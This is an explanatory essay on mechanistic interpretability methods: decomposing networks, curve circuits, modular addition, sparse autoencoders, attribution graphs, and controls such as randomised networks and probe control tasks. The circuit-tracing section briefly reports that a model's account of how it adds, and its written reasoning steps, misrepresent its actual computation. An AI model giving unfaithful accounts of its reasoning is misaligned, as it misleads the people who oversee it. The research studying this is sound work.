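Kästner and Crook hold that researchers can learn how far a network decomposes only by trying to decompose it. If so, researchers need a procedure for doing this. Biologists faced the same problem with cells and brains. In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies that biologists had used, decomposition and localisation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen later added recomposition, in which scientists put the supposed parts back together to see what they do.

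### Decomposition, localisation and recomposition

Functional decomposition splits what a system does into simpler tasks. CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple might split into finding the writing in the picture, recognising the word, and matching the word to a description. Structural decomposition lists the system's parts, such as attention heads and neurons. Localisation assigns tasks to parts, for example by proposing that certain heads find the writing. Rabiza notes that anyone who makes such a proposal must show that something in the system performs the task. Scientists may also infer that a part exists from what it does before they can observe it, as neuroscientists did with ion channels.

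Recomposition tests whether the parts are enough to produce the behavior. Hodgkin and Huxley did something like this when they calculated a whole action potential from their separate rules for the two ion currents. Rabiza treats recomposition as an optional stage.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar routine for networks, in which the researcher breaks the network into components, proposes what each one does, and tests the proposals. If a test fails, the researcher revises either the proposed role or the division into components. The paper contrasts this with research that starts from a human concept and looks for the component that represents it, as the probes for written words in CLIP did. Starting from a concept is quicker, but it can only find concepts that someone thought to look for.

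### Curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Its training did not reward it for detecting curves, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports ten neurons in an early layer that seem to detect them, each responding most strongly to curves at a different angle.

The team began with feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons it always produced pictures of curves, even when the program also rewarded variety. But a picture that maximises a neuron's activation may be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, so the team examined photographs too. One neuron, number 379, fired in 11% of cases, and many of the images that excited it most were of clocks, so perhaps it detected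 clocks.

To find out, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to neuron 379, which gives each earlier neuron's exact contribution. A picture of these contributions showed that curved edges in the images were responsible for the activation. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves he had missed. This is plausible for many of the images, but the neuron could also have a minor second role.

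The team couldn't tell from photographs whether the neurons respond to curves in general or to a fixed set of curved objects, so they drew their own curves, varying the angle, radius, colour and filling. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and filling made little difference. A neuron that recognised only clocks and wheels should not respond this way to plain curves. The team also drew corners, in case the neurons responded to any edge at the right angle, and found that the response grew as the corner became rounder.

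The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Similar scrutiny with photographs showed that a neuron in the next layer responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, although it had looked like another curve detector.

This evidence shows what the neurons respond to. To explain how they come to respond to it, *Curve Circuits* traces the weights backwards. The researchers had already sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families by what excites them. The earliest family consists of Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. These feed detectors of short line fragments, which feed detectors of longer lines and small curves, which feed the ten curve neurons. A neuron that detects arches has positive weights from detectors of rising lines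 on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right, matching the arch's shape. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but it can be described briefly because the ten curve neurons are rotated versions of roughly the same design, so explaining one nearly explains them all.

Chris Olah then recomposed the mechanism by setting the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this design, instead of training it or copying the weights of InceptionV1. The team showed both networks the same drawings. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-made neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and angles. The hand-made neurons are less tolerant of colour and texture.

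Kästner and Crook count this as a severe test, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fit them less well if it were false. Most confirmations of an interpretation are not severe. Someone who believes that a neuron detects curves and looks through the photographs that activate it most will find curves in many of them whether or not the belief is true. Setting weights by hand is a much more severe test, because a description that left out a necessary stage, or got the direction of an influence wrong, would probably yield a network that responded to the wrong shapes or to nothing.

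The test would probably expose a vague or incomplete explanation. It is less able to rule out that InceptionV1 detects curves in some other way, because two different designs can respond alike. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their equations' success in reproducing the action potential was no evidence for the particles they had imagined. The curve explanation is better supported because the design came from InceptionV1's weights, which anyone can inspect. The comparison shows how InceptionV1 detects curves, but it leaves out the rest of the network, so it doesn't show how much the detectors contribute to recognising a clock.

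The investigation was also slow. The team expected to understand the curve neurons in a week and spent months on them.

### Addition on a circle

Most people would expect a vision network to contain curve detectors. Few would have guessed how a small transformer learned to add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers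 call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found their main clue to what the network had learned by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. They applied it to the embedding, the network's table of vectors for the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and later parts of the network used only five of those six, frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

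Waves are useful here because they turn numbers into positions on a circle. Suppose each step of 1 turns a pointer through k/113 of a full circle, where k is a whole number. After 113 steps, the pointer has made k full turns and is back where it started, so 130 steps leave it in the same place as 17. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the result wraps around at 113 without a separate step.

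Write w for the angle of one step, 2πk/113. For each of its five frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding supplies the positions of the two inputs: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
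3. The output weights compare this position with that of every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network adds the results of step 3 across the five frequencies to get a score for each c. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

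For 70 + 60 at frequency 14, each step is about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. Their cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and their sines are −0.884 and 0.405. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.79
sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) ≈ 0.62,

which is the position at 38.2°. The number 17 is at 38.2° too, so it scores 1. But 25 is at 35.0°, close enough to score 0.998. One frequency alone hardly separates these answers, and the others are needed to do so:

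| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

(The table counts all frequencies equally, while the trained network gives some more weight than others.)

Finding waves in the embedding doesn't show that the network calculates in this way, so Nanda and colleagues located the remaining steps by examining the weights and activations. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores make the scores depend almost entirely on ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the activations closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as step 2 requires. Most neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula built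 from sines and cosines of that frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

They then altered the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
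| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These results are stronger evidence than the waves themselves, because a by-product of the calculation could also be periodic, but deleting it wouldn't ruin the answers. Replacing neurons with formulas that explain what they do is also a partial recomposition, and the network kept working with most of its MLP neurons replaced.

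Step 2 remains the least complete part of the explanation. It requires the network to multiply activations together, but an MLP neuron only adds weighted inputs and sets negative totals to zero. The formulas describe the result of this approximate multiplication better than they describe how the neurons produce it.

Knowing the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues watch it form. They saved copies of the network during training and tested each with the five frequencies removed, and again with everything else removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. Then weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. The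 network had therefore been building the ability for thousands of passes before it showed in the test scores. Even so, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would come.

The algorithm a network learns depends on how it is trained as well as on the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other training settings can produce networks that add by a different mechanism.

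The mechanism researchers find can depend heavily on the parts they choose to examine. When researchers applied the same Fourier transform to networks trained to multiply modulo 113, they found nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113, so one can multiply by adding exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is the remainder of 3⁸. Their product, 567, leaves a remainder of 2, and so does 3¹². A transform designed for exponents again reveals a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

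When a network seems to have no parts, researchers may therefore have looked for the wrong ones. In this example, the new choice of parts led to a specific claim about a few frequencies, which could have proved false. Mathematicians already had the right transform for multiplication, but no equivalent is known for English.

### Learning the parts from the data

The components that engineers design into a language model are poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. A sparse autoencoder instead learns candidate parts from the model's activations. It is a small network with a wide middle layer, trained to reproduce its input.

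Suppose x is a list of 512 activations from a language model. The autoencoder computes

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x′ = W₂f + b₂,

where f may contain thousands of numbers. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

(the squared difference between x and x′) + λ × (the sum of the numbers in f).

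The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the use of many features, so training favours features that each account for a lot when active. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

The scheme for storing fur, wheels and writing in two numbers shows why the penalty matters. A picture of wheels gives the numbers (−0.5, 0.87), which equal 1 × wheels. Because the three directions add up to zero, 1.2 × wheels + 0.2 × fur + 0.2 × writing gives the same numbers. Both descriptions are equally accurate, but the penalty is lower for the first, whose strengths add up to 1 rather than 1.6. If most pictures contain only one of the three things, the description with the lower penalty is usually the true one.

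*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study, popularized this approach by splitting 512 neurons into thousands of features. Individual features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text or statements about nutrition. Rabiza describes two further checks. In the first, a language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another model predicted the feature's activations from the description alone. These predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. In the second, the researchers switched on particular features, and the output changed in predictable ways. Only the second check shows that a feature can affect what the model does.

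Researchers choose the number of features in the dictionary. A larger dictionary gives more specific features, so Bricken and colleagues treat its size as a way to adjust the level of detail at which they view the model. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to claim that the model has a definite set of parts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Others returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors, spread over several neurons, that covered angles between those covered by the original ten. Barez and colleagues also list recurring faults in sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some change when the training is repeated. In a fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate where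 a more specific one activates instead, so a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake".

### Tracing a computation through a language model

A list of features breaks a network into parts but does not show how those parts are organised. It may show that a model represents Texas, but not what activates that feature or what it goes on to affect. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for mapping these connections in attribution graphs.

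*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a method that begins by training a "cross-layer transcoder" to approximate the model's MLPs. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it is given. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a "replacement model" made of features instead of neurons. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

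To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections for the difference between the replacement and the original. They also keep each attention head's weighting of the tokens the same as in the original run. With these fixed, one active feature's influence on another is the product of an activation and weights, much like the contributions to the curve neuron. The attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the prompt through the features to the output. A full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the weaker arrows and people group similar features by hand.

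A graph drawn from a replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by changing its features while it ran. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then supported the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since changing the Texas features would not have changed the answer if the model had associated Dallas directly with Austin.

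The researchers used the same approach on rhyming verse. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different second line, ending in "habit". The early features therefore helped determine the ending and probably the words that led up to it.

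For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses features that work like entries in an addition table to find the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. The description and the mechanism can differ because the model could learn to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add by whatever means gave the right next token. The model also produces its description in a separate, later computation, which may not have access to the earlier one.

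Even the steps a model writes before its answer can misrepresent how it got there. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own summary of this research, describes a math problem in which the model started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and chose steps that would lead to it. Someone reading those steps would wrongly conclude that the model had used them to find the number.

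These examples come from the prompts where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graph captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take someone hours to analyse. Corrections for the gap between the replacement model and the original appear in the graph as unexplained influences. Because the method holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one token and not another, which is sometimes what one wants to know.

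The recomposition here is weaker than for curves or modular addition, because nobody built a working adder from the description of the two paths and compared it with Claude on thousands of sums. The interventions show that particular features matter on particular prompts, and extending the explanation to other prompts takes more experiments.

Barez and colleagues also survey other ways of studying a model's internals, including some that translate activations into words. The "logit lens" applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Others insert an activation into a new prompt that asks the model to describe it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A fluent description is easier to read than a graph, but it can be wrong in the same way as the model's account of how it adds, so researchers still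 need to test it by intervention.

Another group of researchers changes the network instead of the tools by training models in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a circuit is small enough to follow. Decomposition becomes easier, but the explanation applies to the new model and not to the ones already in use.

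## When does an explanation of a network show only a correlation?

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first input, x₁, is 1 if a photograph shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if the photograph shows a leash. Each hidden unit copies one input, and the output reads only the first unit:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂.

A probe trained on the hidden units can detect leashes with perfect accuracy, since h₂ indicates whether the photograph shows a leash. But setting h₂ to zero never changes the output, which remains 0 for a leash without a dog and 1 for a dog on a leash. h₂ may even seem to help recognise dogs. If nine in ten photographs with a dog show a leash, and only one in ten without a dog do, h₂ matches the output 90% of the time.

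A network encodes a property if someone can recover the property from its activations. It uses the property if changing that information in the activations would change the output. The network above encodes leashes but doesn't use them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same distinction arises in neuroscience. Neuroscientists can decode what category of object a person is seeing from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

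A pattern that researchers find in a network can therefore mislead them in two ways. It may come from the data or the method of analysis, in which case it would appear no matter what the network had learned. Or the network may encode the information but not use it.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered for a classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that the map should therefore change if what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image networks, including Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Its accuracy on new images was no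 better than chance. If a map looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how the trained network connects images with labels.

Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using any network. Such a map is convincing because one would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

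For integrated gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. With random weights, the shape of the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original ones. The shape stayed visible because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, which is often black. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are.

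*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. With specially made images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. Passing is also modest evidence, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered. Researchers who propose new methods still use the weight test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports randomising the layers of its image classifier to confirm that the saliency maps change.

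### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. No rule of grammar connects the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity.

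| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units had the highest accuracy on parts of speech, but it did nearly as well on arbitrary labels, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

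If they are right, accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as on the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the network's contribution from the probe's. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite.

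Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probing. Some researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a given hidden state will restore an answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must detect something besides position.

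### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for comparable controls across all methods of interpreting networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the scan where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many small volumes separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 500 false alarms.

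The paper repeats this demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The network processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer, the researchers computed the main directions in which the activations varied and checked whether these correlated with the reviews' sentiment, positive or negative. Some of the correlations were statistically significant by the usual standard, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

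The correction would probably remove the correlations, but it doesn't address a probe that succeeds for a real reason. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "awful" go with bad reviews. The probe classifies the review correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed the sentiment.

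*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. A researcher analyses B randomised copies in exactly the same way as the trained network and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. As few as 20 copies can be enough to get below the threshold, since p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them does as well.

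The paper tries this out on three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks:

- **Sentiment:** On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing. None differed significantly from the probes on random networks, though the later layers showed a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
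- **Geography:** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, which by themselves accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and the last ones clearly beat the random layers.

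The first result shows that the probes' accuracy is no evidence that training added anything. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the probes read the average of a sentence's activations, which may lose whatever depends on word order. What a comparison can show also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added to them.

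*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the sample or the random seed, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for their number.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, as a straight line fits a curve poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
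- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher shows, for example, that a probe can read a concept, and claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT illustrates both estimation error and mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks can deal with much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem and calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. A trained network can easily clear that bar without using what the probe detects.

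### Features from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer better evidence than probes, because researchers don't specify in advance which concepts to look for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues scored descriptions of features, much as Bricken and colleagues had done, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The features came from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples. It then received passages with certain words marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the feature was active on those words.

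For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores dropped to nearly chance only when the experimenters gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe. But in the smallest models the trained version scored higher, and Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

The scores did not reflect a difference between the features. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at any depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe, but even a network that has learned nothing can produce one. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

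Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. One version fixed every feature's direction at random, another let the directions move only a little from their random starting points, and a third fixed the pattern of inputs that activates each feature. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on the standard measures. The restricted ones scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model by editing features.

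The last of these measures involves an intervention, so even successful edits don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the network's own parts. The comparison slightly favors the partly random autoencoders, since the rest of each one could still learn and compensate for the random part. The comparison gives reason to distrust the measures, but it doesn't prove that every learned feature is meaningless.

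Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, the best design found almost all of them, while another found 3 of the 3,200. Reproducing activations accurately is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

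### Information that a task doesn't need

Controls of this kind can show that training put some information into a network. Whether the network uses that information is a separate question, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network's activations.

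For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. If a probe's accuracy measured how much a network relies on tense, the first figure should have been clearly lower.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a related comparison, starting from random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that the experimenters had scattered through the data as random noise. All of these networks were small and predate today's transformers, but the reason for the result is quite general, since training corrects errors and can leave in place information that causes none.

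### The dispute over attention

Attention weights look like better evidence of what a network uses than a probe does, because they are part of the network's own calculation. Many researchers therefore presented them as explanations, using heatmaps to show which words in a film review had supposedly led the network to call it negative.

Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and were common before transformers. They argued that if attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the output. They ranked words by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged about 0.37 for film reviews. In a task that sorted messages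 about hockey from messages about baseball, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative review, the network had attended most to the word "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006.

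Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with equal weights for all words and a measure of how much attention varies between training runs. They also trained models to produce misleading attention. Even when this worked, the misleading weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the original weights contained something the misleading ones lacked.

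I think both sides were partly right. Jain and Wallace showed that one can't tell from a heatmap which words the answer depended on. But finding other weights that give the same answer doesn't show that the actual weights played no part in it. In a recurrent network, the activations at "was" may already contain information about "waste" a few words away, so attending to either could have the same effect. Attention agreed much better with gradients in simpler networks that process each word separately, at about 0.65 for film reviews, which fits this suggestion.

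The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* described the dispute as unlikely to end soon. Researchers can avoid it by treating attention as a clue and testing it by intervention, as Hufe and colleagues did with CLIP's attention heads.

### Visible patterns in latent reasoning

Many language models write out steps before they answer. Latent reasoning models instead feed some of their own activations back in as input for several rounds, without turning them into words. Researchers call these activations continuous thoughts and, with no text to read, have looked for signs of reasoning in them. The results seemed encouraging. In Coconut, a model that had learned to find paths through networks of connected points, the thoughts appeared to hold several candidate paths at once and then narrow them down, as a systematic search would. In CODI, another such model, researchers could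 decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the thoughts, as if from a scratchpad.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small, with six thoughts each, and compared them with models that lacked the supposed cause of the patterns. The most informative of these had Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens in place of thoughts, so it had no feedback. It showed the same signs of search and produced decodable intermediate results in arithmetic more often than CODI did. Disturbing Coconut's training schedule reversed the search pattern even though the feedback remained. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback that was supposed to explain it.

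The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Path-finding | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut found paths just as well without the thoughts that researchers had interpreted as a search. In arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without its thoughts, while the version with the disturbed schedule improved. Patching gave similar results. When the model was working on the wrong problem, copying in the thoughts from the right one did nothing to restore the right path. But in arithmetic, copying in all the thoughts together restored much of the original answer for Coconut and CODI.

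The path-finding thoughts may influence a model's answer even if the model can reach that answer without them. Aswal and colleagues amplified the thoughts along the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. In Coconut, strong amplification changed path-finding answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. However, some amplifications were as large as a hundredfold, and they acknowledge that interventions can push a model into states it doesn't normally reach. The models were also small, and each had learned only one task, so larger models might depend on their thoughts differently.

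### What correlations are good for

Researchers often get the idea for a causal experiment from correlational methods. Nanda and colleagues, for example, knew which frequencies to delete from their adding network only because they had first noticed the waves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its statistical demands because the work is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them.

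Probes also need so little compute that they can run all the time. Reading a linear probe from a list of 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiplications, whereas producing a single token with a language model that has billions of parameters takes billions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on putting probes into production with Rakuten to detect personal data. For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the model uses what the probe reads, because a filter for home addresses, for example, needs only activations that encode whether the text contains one.

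A correlation can also predict a network's output well, as long as conditions stay as they were when it was measured. In the network that detects dogs, the leash unit matches the output for 90% of photographs as long as dogs and leashes usually appear together. It would match the output much less often on photographs from an animal shelter where the dogs wear no leashes. Adjusting the unit would not correct the network's mistakes on any photograph.

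## Which experiments show that a component does causal work, and what work it does?

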